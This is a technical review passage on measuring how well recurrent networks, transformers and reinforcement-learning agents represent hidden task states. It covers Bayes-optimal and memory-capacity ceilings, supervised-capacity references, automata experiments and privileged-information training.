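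In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs and LSTMs, to estimate the future reward of each action. During training, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the beliefs from a filter. In one task, an agent learns at the start of a corridor whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and has to remember this until it gets there.

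With a corridor of length 50 and no randomness in the agent's movement, there are 102 possible states, counting both the agent's position and the treasure's location. An optimal agent visits them equally often, so the hidden state can hold at most log2(102) = 6.67 bits of information about the current state. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

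These results are 97% and 91% of the limit, and the true figures may be higher because the estimation method is designed to give a lower bound on the information. The best decoder's accuracy can differ from these percentages. By a standard inequality, its error rate is at most half the number of missing bits. The error rate could therefore be as high as 9% in the shorter corridor, where 0.17 bits are missing, and 33% in the longer one, where 0.66 bits are missing.

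The total also does not show which part of the state is missing. In the shorter corridor, position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits and the treasure's location for the other one. A network that tracked its position perfectly but stored nothing about the treasure's location would hold 85% of the information and still turn the wrong way half the time. Lambrechts and colleagues found that no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward, but 5 bits would not be enough if they were all about position.

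The researchers also added variables that were irrelevant to reward, which the agent observed with noise. Over training, the hidden states came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. The exact filter tracks both, so a Bayes-optimal limit for the full state can be far above what a network needs to reach to maximize reward. The same is true of automata that have more states than their task needs.

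Lambrechts and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences with more random actions than the agents usually took. The information increased over training even with fully random actions, but it was lower when the actions were more random.

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, recurrent networks and transformers trained to predict the next observation both came very close to the Bayes-optimal loss. The transformers represented the walker's position and the time in a distinct layer, while the recurrent networks had no separate stage for this, so optimal prediction did not guarantee a particular format. Optimal prediction also does not always require the full state. In one version of the task, obstacles give three positions the same probabilities for the next move, so a network can predict the next move optimally without telling the positions apart,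 although it may need the distinction later.

The success of linear networks is more surprising, because dividing by Z_t makes the forward filter nonlinear. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* compares exact filters with purely linear recurrent networks followed by a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities. Both trained networks and networks with weights set by hand made nearly optimal predictions. The trained ones also developed low-dimensional representations of the state probabilities, though their training never included the states.

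Zhao and colleagues help to explain this. If transitions are deterministic and one-to-one, each step only rearranges the entries of the old belief before the filter multiplies them by the new evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the update becomes linear:

```
w_t = P w_{t-1} + log P(x_t | each state)
```

Here w_t contains the logarithm of the belief in each state, up to a shared constant, and P is the matrix that rearranges the entries. The constant doesn't change which state is most probable, so a linear probe can reach the Bayes-optimal limit on such a network by picking the largest entry of w_t.

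When transitions depart from the deterministic pattern with a probability proportional to ε, Zhao and colleagues use a filter that discounts old evidence slightly at each step. They prove that its long-run error shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε) as ε approaches 0, the same rate as for the exact filter. The two filters' errors can still differ, but the difference was small in simulations of the two-state task, with 20,000 runs for each value of ε.

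They also compared filters as memories for PPO agents in a game with 12 positions on a ring. Agents that received the exact belief earned the most reward. The linear filter built from the game's known dynamics did better than any memory trained from scratch. One common type of linear network needed 256 units to match a 12-unit network modelled on the filter.

The format of the exact filter's output also mattered here. Agents that received logarithms instead of probabilities learned slowly, and their results varied widely, because the logarithms drifted further and further below zero. Both formats implied the same belief, so a low reward would not show that an agent's memory lacked the state.

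*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about training for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Its non-recurrent model passes a fixed window of past inputs and outputs through one linear hidden layer to predict the next few outputs. Under standard conditions, the hidden layer of the best-fitting model approaches the Kalman filter's estimates, up to an invertible linear transformation. The transformation does not matter to a linear probe, because the probe's weights can undo it. The remaining difference between the hidden layer and the Kalman estimates shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the length of the training data.

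An experimenter can still miss an optimal quantity by measuring the wrong signal. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, calculated exactly how much a new observation should be expected to change a forecast. Read directly, the forget gate of a trained recurrent network, which controls how much of the old memory it keeps, did not track this quantity, but a supervised linear probe of the full vector of gate values did.

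### What a hidden state of limited size can hold

The best-known limit on memory in recurrent networks is due to Jaeger (2001). Feed a network a sequence of independent random numbers and, for each delay k, fit a linear readout that tries to reproduce x_{t−k} from h_t. Let MC_k be the squared correlation between the readout's output and the true value. The sum over all delays is the network's total linear memory capacity, and it cannot exceed the number of units N:

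```
MC = Σ_k MC_k ≤ N
```

Capacity is limited because independent inputs are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular directions, and N units can span at most N directions. Two units could store the last two inputs exactly, for a capacity of 1 + 1 = 2. One unit that stores the sum of the two inputs would correlate partly with each, for a capacity of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The bound fails if the inputs depend on one another. For example, if every input in a sequence is the same number, one unit can reproduce all of them, and the sum has no upper limit. Inputs in on-policy data are often dependent, because the agent's choices can depend on what has happened so far.

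Dambre and colleagues extended the bound in 2012 from past inputs to functions of them, such as squares and products. The readout is trained to reproduce each function in a mutually uncorrelated set. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* uses products of Legendre polynomials, a standard set of this kind. The information processing capacity is the sum of the squared correlations between the readout's outputs and their target functions, and it cannot exceed the number of linearly independent units.

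According to *Embedding Bifurcations into Pneumatic Artificial Muscle*, the sum equals that number if the network has the echo state property, meaning that the effect of its initial hidden state fades over time. The inputs must again be independent, and they must enter the network linearly because a nonlinear encoding distorts the measured capacities (*A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory*).

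Neither bound is very informative for small automata. If the inputs are random bits written as −1 and 1, parity is the product of all the bits so far, which is a single function. More generally, indicator variables for the k states of an automaton span at most k − 1 directions once we subtract their means, because the indicators always add up to 1. The largest automaton in Allchin has 20 states and so needs at most 19 directions. The GRU has 128 units, so the calculated ceiling is 1.

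The bound applies to squared correlations rather than accuracy, so a linear probe might reach perfect accuracy even when the network has too few units for the bound to allow perfect correlations. For example, a hidden state with two units can place 20 task states at 20 points around a circle. A linear probe can give each state a score that is highest at that state's point, which lets it identify all 20 without error.

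Measured memory capacity is also open to doubt. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* explains that a linear network's capacity equals the rank of its controllability matrix, which is the number of hidden-state directions the inputs can reach, but many studies had reported measurements that disagree with this result. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) note that the rank is almost always the maximum for typical random weights, so capacity hardly distinguishes one linear network from another. They found that the capacity of random nonlinear networks could take any value between its known bounds depending only on the scale of the inputs, and they conclude that the measure has "no practical value". This seems fair for its use as a ceiling, since an experimenter could change the ceiling just by multiplying the inputs by a constant.

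Another bound comes from counting bits. A computer stores each entry of the hidden state with finite precision. If the state has d entries of p bits each, it can take at most 2^(dp) values, so it holds at most d × p bits of information about anything. Chen and colleagues stress that this is only an upper bound, because a network may never reach most of those values. The count must also include everything the network carries forward, such as the separate cell state of an LSTM.

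If the M task states are equally likely, the probe's accuracy is at most 2^(dp) / M, because it can make only one guess for each value of a hidden state with d units at p bits each. If a hidden state had only 3 bits and the automaton had 20 states, accuracy could not exceed 8/20 = 0.40. But a GRU with 128 units at 32 bits each has 4,096 bits, and identifying one of 20 states takes about 4.3 bits, so this limit does not restrict the probe's accuracy.

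Bit counts are more useful for tasks that require a network to store a long list exactly. A thousand random bytes contain 8,000 bits, so the same GRU could not hold them all. In a retrieval test by Chen and colleagues, a model with a recurrent state of 64 numbers had an error rate of 99.4%. Adding one attention layer, which can look up earlier items directly, reduced the error rate to zero. As they acknowledge, the extra layer also gave the second model more memory than the first.

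Networks can fail even when their state has far more bits than the task requires. In Csordás and colleagues' repeat task, the longest sequences contain about 44 bits. The 48-unit GRUs had 1,536 bits at 32-bit precision but still made some errors. A bit count doesn't measure whether the update rule can keep the right information from one step to the next, or whether training can find weights that do so.

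For a task the size of Allchin's, these size limits all give a ceiling of 1, so dividing by them gives the same result as headroom recovery. In a larger task, a bound might be below 1 but still well above what the architecture can achieve, which would make the recovery fraction too low. Finding a tighter ceiling for a particular architecture usually requires training it on the true task state and measuring its supervised capacity.

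## Measuring supervised capacity

Supervised capacity comes from an experiment rather than a calculation, so how much it proves depends on the score that the experiment produces.

### The procedure

The experimenter starts with a fresh network that has the same architecture as the one under test: the same kind of recurrent unit, the same number of hidden units and the same inputs. A linear output layer turns the hidden state at each step into a probability for each task state. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

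```
loss = − average over steps of log p(q_t | h_t)
```

The loss is small when the network gives the true state a high probability. Unlike fitting a probe, this training also adjusts the recurrent weights, so the network can learn to track the state.

The distribution of training sequences must be specified, because a network may track the state on some sequences but not on others. Allchin uses random play, so the result does not depend on any agent's behaviour.

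Testing starts with held-out sequences of the same lengths as in training and then moves to longer ones. Longer sequences help distinguish a network that has learned the automaton's update rule from one whose method works only up to the training lengths. In Allchin's tests, a supervised GRU predicted the state with an accuracy of 1.00, even at four times the training length.

The output layer's accuracy is enough to show that the architecture can hold the state. To calculate a recovery fraction, it is safer to freeze the supervised network, discard its output layer, and fit a new probe on the same number of episodes as the agent's probe.

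The experimenter should also repeat the training from several random initialisations. One successful run shows that suitable weights exist, so the best run matters most for the ceiling. The spread between runs shows how reliably training finds such weights.

The skylines that Belinkov describes include dedicated models of any design. A larger model could show that the input determines the task state, but showing that the agent's architecture can track that state requires a network with the same architecture.

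### What the score proves

Apart from sampling error, three quantities always come in the same order:

```
supervised capacity ≤ best accuracy of any weights ≤ Bayes-optimal limit
```

The middle quantity is the true ceiling for the architecture, and nobody can measure it directly. If supervised capacity is 1, all three quantities must be equal. This proves that suitable weights exist and that gradient descent found them when given labels.

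Even if a test of 10,000 independent predictions finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. Predictions within an episode are not independent, so the margin of error is wider in practice.

A lower score proves much less. If the supervised network reaches 0.70, the architecture can reach at least 0.70, but its best weights might reach 0.95. Using 0.70 as the ceiling then makes the agent look better than it is. For example, if majority accuracy is 0.40 and the agent's probe scores 0.60, the agent covers about 67% of the range between majority accuracy and a ceiling of 0.70, but only about 36% if the ceiling is 0.95.

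| Ceiling | Calculation | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised score, 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Best possible weights, 0.95 | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.36 |

The supervised network's score does not show that training on the agent's own objective could produce the same weights, because the supervised network receives the correct state at every step, while Allchin's agent receives a single reward at the end of each episode.

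Training objectives that look similar can favour different weights. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies a simple formal language for which theory provides an exactly correct network, and shows that this network is not an optimum of commonly used training objectives, even with standard techniques that favour simple weights. It is an optimum under a minimum description length objective, which penalises the length of the network's description as well as its errors. Supervised training can therefore fail to find a correct network because of its objective, even if the architecture, data and optimiser are all adequate.

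Reinforcement learning adds further obstacles. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) notes that policies with memory are notoriously hard to optimise, so a policy without memory may settle in a better local optimum. In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) compared 13 memory models on 15 tasks that hide part of the state. They report a disconnect between memory models' performance in supervised learning and in reinforcement learning. Agents without memory were competitive in some navigation tasks. For instance, following the walls is a good way to explore many mazes and requires no map. An architecture might have full capacity for the state of such a task while the reward does little to encourage its use.

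### When the score falls short

Allchin also tested two other architectures, and both failed on longer sequences, though for different reasons.

The window network was an MLP that received only the most recent symbols, usually the last eight. Its accuracy on longer sequences was at chance. For parity, we can prove that no training would have helped. Under random play, the symbols before the window are equally likely to contain an even or an odd number of 1s, so the last eight symbols give no information about the overall parity, and the Bayes-optimal accuracy is 0.5. The same network could predict the state perfectly if the state were the last bit.

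The other was a plain transformer, which receives the entire sequence. Its accuracy on longer parity sequences was 0.54, also close to chance. Here the input determines the answer, so the failure must come from the architecture or its training.

Theory does not settle which of these is responsible. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that transformers with hard attention, where each head attends to a single position, cannot recognise parity for all lengths. The proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits so that heads attend to those bits and the output depends on only a few of the rest. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must get at least one of the two inputs wrong.

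The proof does not cover ordinary transformers, which use soft attention that averages over many positions. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) constructs another with three layers. These transformers may differ from Allchin's in important ways, so they do not prove that his could represent parity, but they do show that an accuracy of 0.54 is poor evidence that transformers in general cannot.

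Chiang and Cholak also found that transformers trained to recognise strings that start with a 1 could fail on longer strings, and that a simple change improved their performance. Poor results on longer sequences can therefore reflect a fixable detail of the design rather than a basic limit.

Too little data can have the same effect, as Allchin found with barcodes. An EAN barcode is valid if its digits, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, add up to a multiple of 10. An automaton that checks this has to track the remainder of the running sum (ten possible values) and the next multiplier (two), so it needs 20 states. Each state has a transition for each of the ten digits, which makes 200 transitions, compared with six for the modulo-3 counter.

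The supervised GRU underfitted this automaton with Allchin's default of 10,000 training samples. With 104,000 samples and the same architecture, its accuracy was 1.0 on both validation sequences and longer ones, so the lower score was due to a shortage of data.

The larger dataset shows that the GRU can track 20 states, which the smaller dataset had left in doubt. The agent's probe gap on the same automaton was only 0.03 because its training signal did not lead it to learn the state. It had enough experience, since Allchin's standard PPO run contains about 384,000 episodes and 6.9 million steps.

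The amount of data needed may be roughly predictable. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate randomly generated finite-state transducers, which are automata that also write output symbols. The networks tended either to learn a transducer perfectly or to fail outright. To succeed, they seemed to need about 400 training examples that used each transition.

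If each of Allchin's samples is a single labelled step, 10,000 samples give an average of 50 per transition, below the threshold of 400, and 104,000 give 520, above it. If each sample is a whole sequence, the coverage is much higher and the smaller dataset might already have passed the threshold. Valvoda and colleagues also found an exception in SCAN, a hand-made dataset, so the threshold is not a general rule.

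Still, their result is a reason not to stop adding data too early. If networks move abruptly from failure to success, a score that stays low at several small sample sizes is weak evidence of a limit. It makes more sense to check how often the rarest transition appears in the training data, and to keep adding data until coverage is clearly no longer the problem.

### Ceilings that stay partial

Reaching a perfect score sometimes takes an impractical amount of data or training. Allchin encountered this problem with Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment presents each step of an automaton as text and replaces the symbols with arbitrary tokens, so the model cannot simply recognise a familiar counting task.

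To measure a ceiling, Allchin used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Allchin trained the added weights to predict the true state. The scores below are the share of the possible improvement in balanced accuracy that the models achieved on held-out episodes. The ranges cover four model sizes, with one run for each.

| Task | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
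|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.66–0.90 | 0.30–0.54 | 0.23–0.64 |
| Modulo-3 counter | 0.48–0.60 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Modulo-5 counter | 0.52–0.57 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.17–0.19 |
| Modulo-7 counter | 0.49–0.62 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.13–0.17 |

Scores fell sharply as episodes became longer, and using larger models did not fix this. At 24 steps, the largest and smallest models scored within 0.04 of each other on every counter except parity, where training was unstable.

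Allchin calls these results "achieved recovery" and treats them as lower bounds on what the models could hold. That seems right, and comparison with the original models strengthens the case. Before LoRA training, a probe of the 3-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 on the 8-step modulo-5 counter, where chance is 0.20. That is (0.61 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.51 of the possible improvement over chance. After training on the true state, this fraction was 0.53, so the training added almost nothing.

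In another comparison, the LoRA result, meant as an upper bound, is lower than the result from a probe of the original model. That probe, described earlier, scored 0.87 on the 8-step modulo-7 counter, which is 0.85 of the possible improvement. The LoRA figure for the same counter, length and model size is 0.49. The comparison is not exact, because the agent chose 80% of the symbols in the original model's setting, which may have made the state easier to predict. But it suggests that a single LoRA run can fall well short of what a model can represent.

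Dividing by such a ceiling would be misleading. If a model trained with reinforcement learning had a recovery of 0.15 on the 24-step modulo-5 counter, dividing by a ceiling of 0.17 would give a recovery fraction of 0.88, even though the probe could barely read the state. Reporting the 0.15 itself is more informative, alongside the LoRA score as the best result so far.

### Supervised references in other networks

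Researchers have used similar ceilings for non-recurrent networks. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how well image encoders capture the state of 22 Atari games. They used the games' source code to find where the console's memory stores quantities such as the ball's position or the number of lives, then fitted linear probes to predict these quantities from each encoder's output.

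One encoder and its linear probe learned together from the correct values. Anand and colleagues describe this encoder as a "best-case performance bound". The others included an untrained encoder and the paper's own method, ST-DIM, which learns without labels by relating patches of consecutive frames. All the encoders had the same basic convolutional architecture and output 256 numbers.

The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance false positives against missed cases. Anand and colleagues collected one set of data from random play and another from agents trained with PPO.

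| Encoder | Random play | PPO play |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| PPO agent | – | 0.27 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Supervised | 0.82 | 0.78 |

On random play, ST-DIM scores 0.68, which is (0.68 − 0.14) / (0.82 − 0.14) = 0.79 of the way from 0.14 to the supervised encoder's score of 0.82. If the ceiling were a perfect score of 1, the figure would be 0.63.

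The averages don't show that the supervised encoder was outscored in some games, so its score was not always an upper bound. On Bowling, ST-DIM scored 0.96 and the supervised encoder 0.95, a difference small enough to be noise. The gap was larger for Tennis on the PPO data, where the supervised encoder scored 0.61, ST-DIM 0.65 and the PPO agent's own encoder 0.66. With a majority score of 0.15, the agent's recovery fraction would be 0.51 / 0.46 = 1.11. Overfitting is one possible explanation, since supervised training adjusts a whole encoder to the labels, whereas a probe adjusts only a linear readout.

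Low supervised scores are also hard to interpret. On random play, the supervised encoder reached only 0.52 for Asteroids. The image may not show everything in the console's memory, the encoder may be too small, or the training may have been inadequate. We can't tell these explanations apart without separately calculating the Bayes-optimal limit.

The PPO agents are the closest parallel to Allchin's. On average, their encoders recovered 0.24 of the supervised range (0.16 / 0.67), less than the 0.40 that an untrained encoder recovered. Reward training seems to have made the game state harder to read in most games, though Anand and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

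Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) use a better name for this kind of ceiling, an "optimization-limited reference". In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, they measured how much of a convolutional layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. For each layer of nine image-recognition networks, they compared the trained weights with random weights and with an "end-to-end" encoder trained together with the decoder to reconstruct the input. The end-to-end encoder's score is the reference.

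The end-to-end encoder scored higher than both the trained and the random weights in nearly every layer. Where it scored lower, the reference score could not be the true maximum, because other weights had scored higher.

The score of any recurrent network with the same architecture is a lower bound on what the best weights could achieve, whatever the network's training objective was. If an agent or another reference scores higher than the supervised network, the experimenter should raise the ceiling to match, then measure the new ceiling on fresh data, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

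### Recovery on 153 random automata

Supervised capacity is most useful when it reaches 1, because a low probe score then cannot be due to the architecture. Allchin relied on this in a study of 153 randomly generated automata, each with three to seven states and two or three input symbols.

The study tested whether the structure of an automaton predicts if an agent will learn its state. Allchin focused on permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. In the parity automaton, for example, a 0 leaves both states unchanged and a 1 swaps them, so the current state depends on every earlier symbol. An automaton that stores only the last bit is not a permutation automaton, because a 0 takes every state to the same next state.

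Low-leverage permutation automata, which Allchin expected to be the hardest, make up only about 1% of randomly generated automata that pass the study's filter, so he sampled the groups separately. Leverage is the share of the possible improvement over random play that an agent can achieve when it controls only half the steps:

```
leverage = (optimal − random) / (full control − random)
```

Each term is the probability of ending in an accepting state. The filter removed automata where random play was already close to optimal or where the best achievable success rate was at least 0.98.

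Allchin trained five GRU agents with PPO for each automaton, 765 in total. Supervised GRUs reached an accuracy of about 1.0, including on longer sequences. Failure meant an average headroom recovery below 0.5.

| Group | Automata | Recovery below 0.5 | Average probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, low leverage | 65 | 56 | 0.13 |
| Permutation, high leverage | 38 | 30 | 0.16 |
| Non-permutation | 50 | 20 | 0.35 |

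Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 (83%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 89%) fell below the threshold, compared with 20 of the other 50 (40%). High leverage did not help nearly as much as Allchin had expected, since 30 of the 38 high-leverage automata also fell below the threshold.

The overall failure rate of 106 in 153 depends on how many automata Allchin chose from each group, so it does not estimate how often agents fail on automata in general. The rates within each group are more meaningful.

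The MLP and random-play checks described earlier gave a similar permutation result in all four combinations:

| Probe and data | All failures | Permutation (of 103) | Others (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on-policy | 106 | 86 | 20 |
| MLP, on-policy | 103 | 86 | 17 |
| Linear, random play | 112 | 93 | 19 |
| MLP, random play | 109 | 93 | 16 |

The three failures that disappeared with the MLP were all on non-permutation automata. Random play widened the difference between the groups, with failures on 90% of the permutation automata.

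The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, so Allchin also varied it from 0.3 to 0.7. The number of failures rose from 86 to 116, and the share of permutation automata that failed rose from 75% to 87%. Average recovery was below 0.3 for 86 automata, between 0.3 and 0.7 for 30, and at least 0.7 for 37, so the choice of threshold within this range affected the result for only about a fifth of them.

A smaller test suggests that the pattern is not specific to GRUs. Allchin trained LSTM agents on the first 33 automata, again with saturated capacity, and they failed on 22 of the 24 where the GRUs had failed.

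### When low recovery is a learning failure

Allchin treats low recovery on these automata as a failure of learning, because the supervised GRUs show that the architecture can represent the state. This follows only if the supervised network and the agent are comparable in other ways besides architecture.

Allchin measured supervised capacity on random play, but the main recovery scores come from the agents' own play, and this mismatch may be a problem. With two symbols and control over half the steps, an agent can make a particular 16-step sequence up to 1.5^16, or about 660, times as likely as it is under random play. In principle, a supervised network could score almost 1.0 on random play and still fail on the sequences an agent produces most often.

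The experimenter can check for this problem by testing the supervised network on the agent's sequences or by probing the agent on random play. Allchin did the latter and found slightly more failures, so the problem does not explain the low scores.

An agent also has to use its hidden state to choose actions and estimate future reward, while the supervised network can use all its units to store the task state. With at most seven states, 128 units should be plenty for both uses. In a larger task, the two uses might compete, and supervised capacity could then overstate how much an agent can store about the task state.

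Most of these agents had learned neither the state nor a good substitute for it. If recovery was low because the agents did not need the state, they should still have earned a high reward. But they reached 85% of the best achievable success rate on only 2 of the 106 automata, and the median was 48%.

"Learning failure" is a fair description of such cases, but it covers several causes. Sometimes the agent needs more training. When Allchin trained A2C agents on the modulo-3 counter for five times as long, their probe gap rose from 0.02 to 0.34, and their success rate rose from 51% to 95% of the optimum. On parity, the same increase left the probe gap at 0.02 and the success rate at the level of random play. Supervised GRUs master both tasks, with probe gaps of about 0.60 and 0.46, so one could not have predicted from capacity alone which task the longer training would help with.

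Allchin suggests that permutation automata make it hard for an agent to learn early actions from reward. Suppose an agent playing parity chooses a symbol, and the environment later adds a random one. Even and odd are then equally likely whatever the agent chose, so the final reward carries no information about that choice unless the agent later responds to the random symbol.

For an agent that does not yet respond to what it observes, Allchin proves an upper bound on the average learning signal from an action with s steps still to come:

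```
signal ≤ B · √(number of states) · (c + (1 − c)σ)^s
```

c is the probability that the agent controls a step, B limits how strongly one action can affect the weights, and σ measures how much of the difference between states remains after a random symbol. For parity, σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 the last factor halves at every step and is about 0.001 after ten steps. For the modulo-5 counter, σ is about 0.81, so the factor is 0.37 after ten steps.

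Supervised training avoids this problem because each label arrives at the step it describes. The labels for the first few steps may be especially helpful, since the network only has to combine one or two symbols to predict them, and the same update rule works for the rest of the sequence.

The bound is a plausible explanation, but it does not prove that reward training must fail. An agent can escape the bound by reacting to the random symbols, and signals from later steps also change the weights that process earlier steps. The bound also does not explain most of the 20 failures on non-permutation automata, where early actions usually continue to affect the reward. Allchin looked for a structural property that would predict those failures and did not find one.

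The scores of individual agents could help separate these causes. An average recovery of 0.4 might come from five agents that each recovered 0.4, or from two that learned the state perfectly and three that learned nothing. The second case would prove that reward training can find suitable weights for that automaton, which results from supervised networks can't prove. The low average would then be due to training not finding those weights reliably.

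## Measuring a reference trained with privileged information

Supervised capacity doesn't take the agent's own task into account. A closer comparison keeps the agent's training set-up and adds the true state. If the probe score then rises sharply, the agent's low score was at least partly due to a lack of feedback about the state.

Privileged information is available in training but not in deployment. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives an example from Vapnik and Vashist, who proposed learning with privileged information in 2009. In the example, doctors want to predict the outcome of an operation from what they know beforehand. The records of past patients also contain notes from during and after surgery. Those notes can improve training, but the finished predictor has to work without them. In a simulated task, the privileged information is the true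 state.

### Target, input or reward

An experimenter can use the true state in training as a target, as an input, or as a source of reward.

When the state is a target, an extra output layer (a "head") predicts it from the hidden state, and the training loss includes the prediction error. The state is never an input to the network, so the experimenter can remove the head after training and run the network on the history alone.

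*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang et al., 2026) trained a policy for legged robots this way. The policy uses an LSTM that receives measurements of the robot's own body and movement but no view of the ground. In training, a second head predicts the terrain and the robot's physical state at the next step. The deployed policy does not use this head, but linear probes could still read information about these variables from the layer just before the action output. The policy reached a terrain level 15% higher than the strongest baseline that couldn't see the ground.

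If the history does not determine the state, the target can be a belief about the state instead. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a loss with separately weighted terms for the belief's mean and spread.

When the state is an input, the network receives q_t along with x_t. This network can be the teacher for a student that receives only ordinary observations and learns to imitate it.

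The state can also determine part of the reward. Allchin tested this with a method called potential-based shaping, which changes the reward at each step to

```
shaped reward = reward + γ Φ(q_{t+1}) − Φ(q_t)
```

Φ is the oracle value, the probability of finishing in an accepting state under the best possible play, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose an agent on the modulo-3 counter has two steps left, the remainder is 1, and remainder 0 is the accepting state. Its chance of success is 0.56. Symbol 1 moves the counter to remainder 0 and raises the chance to 0.75, for a shaped reward of 0.18. Symbol 0 moves it to remainder 2, from which success is impossible, for a shaped reward of −0.56. Without shaping, both rewards would be zero at this step.

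A privileged critic is similar. It estimates future reward during training, and the actor, which chooses the actions, learns from its estimates. The critic can receive the true state even if the actor doesn't. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) notes that a critic which receives only the state biases the actor's training. One reason is that the same state can be worth more to an agent that remembers how it got there. Also giving the critic the history or a belief addresses this bias.

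Some systems combine several uses. *PIGDreamer* (2025) uses privileged information for representations, predictors and critics, and turns off all these components in deployment.

| Use of the true state | Input when probed | Does the Bayes-optimal limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a head | History | Yes |
| Reward or critic | History | Yes |
| Input to the network | History and state | No |
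| Input to a teacher that a student imitates | History (student) | Yes, for the student |

### Why the state as an input sets a different standard

In the earlier example of a bit with three noisy observations, the Bayes-optimal limit is 0.896. A network that receives the bit itself can copy it into its hidden state, so a probe can score 1. No network that receives only the observations could match this, whatever its size or training.

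In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the potential benefit of privileged information from the benefit a predictor realizes. They measure the potential benefit by comparing a predictor that has the information during both training and prediction with one that never has it. A deployable predictor can use the information only during training, so it may realize only part of the potential benefit, or none.

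One way to make the privileged predictor deployable is to average its output over the possible values of the missing information, weighted by their probability given the ordinary input. When the target is the bit, the predictor outputs the value it receives, so the average is the belief, and accuracy falls from 1 to the Bayes-optimal limit of 0.896.

In Allchin's basic setting, the Bayes-optimal limit is already 1, so a network that receives the state as input can't exceed it. But the network could copy each state as it arrives without learning the transition table, so its score would not show that the architecture can track the state from symbols.

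The same problem arises when a student imitates the actions of a teacher that has privileged information. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a note on the far wall shows which. A teacher that sees the prize walks straight to the correct door. A student that imitates it never learns to read the note, so it can only choose at random, even though reading the note would let it choose correctly. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns by imitation.

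Researchers have tried to close this gap by restricting the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalizes the teacher for actions that differ from the student's. *RAIL* (2026) lets the teacher act only on a representation that can be recovered from the student's observations. A restricted teacher might set a fairer standard than one with the full state, though its score would depend on how well the restriction works.

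Using the state as a target is a simpler way to measure a probe's ceiling, because the resulting network takes the same inputs as the agent.

### Adding a loss for the true state

The privileged-auxiliary reference starts with a new network that has the same architecture, environment, optimizer and number of updates as the agent, plus a linear head for the task state. Training minimises

```
L = L_task + λ L_state
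```

L_task is the agent's usual loss, L_state is the same cross-entropy loss as for supervised capacity, and λ sets the weight of L_state. At each update, the current policy generates episodes, the simulator supplies the true state at every step, and gradients from both losses update the recurrent weights. After training, the experimenter discards the head and fits a new probe, as for supervised capacity.

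With λ = 0, this is the agent's ordinary training. As λ grows, it approaches supervised training, but on sequences from the network's own policy. The reference's score can therefore vary with λ.

The two losses compete if different values of the same weights minimize them. Suppose a network has one weight w, a task loss of (w − 1)² and a state loss of (w + 1)². The total, with the state loss multiplied by λ, is smallest at w = (1 − λ) / (1 + λ). This is 1 for λ = 0, 0 for λ = 1, and −0.8 for λ = 9, so changing λ to improve one loss always worsens the other. A network with a separate weight for each loss could reduce both to zero, and λ would mainly affect how quickly it learns each part.

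The losses can also help each other. In Allchin's experiments with PPO, the auxiliary loss raised reward from 72% to 98% of the optimum on the modulo-5 counter and from 46% to 89% on the modulo-11 counter. On the modulo-3 counter, where PPO alone already earned 94%, the auxiliary loss added only 3 percentage points.

A second example shows less benefit. In *PrivilegedDreamer*, Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five control tasks with hidden parameters, such as friction or the mass of an object. The original method earned an average reward of 473. Adding only a loss for predicting the hidden parameters gave 442, a difference small enough to be noise. The full system, which also passed the estimated parameters to the policy and other parts of the model, scored 669.

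Byrd and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary loss alone is not enough, because the information remains too indirect for the networks that need it. They measured reward rather than probe scores, so the hidden state might have contained the parameters even if the policy did not use them well. A privileged-auxiliary reference can therefore have a high probe score and a low reward.

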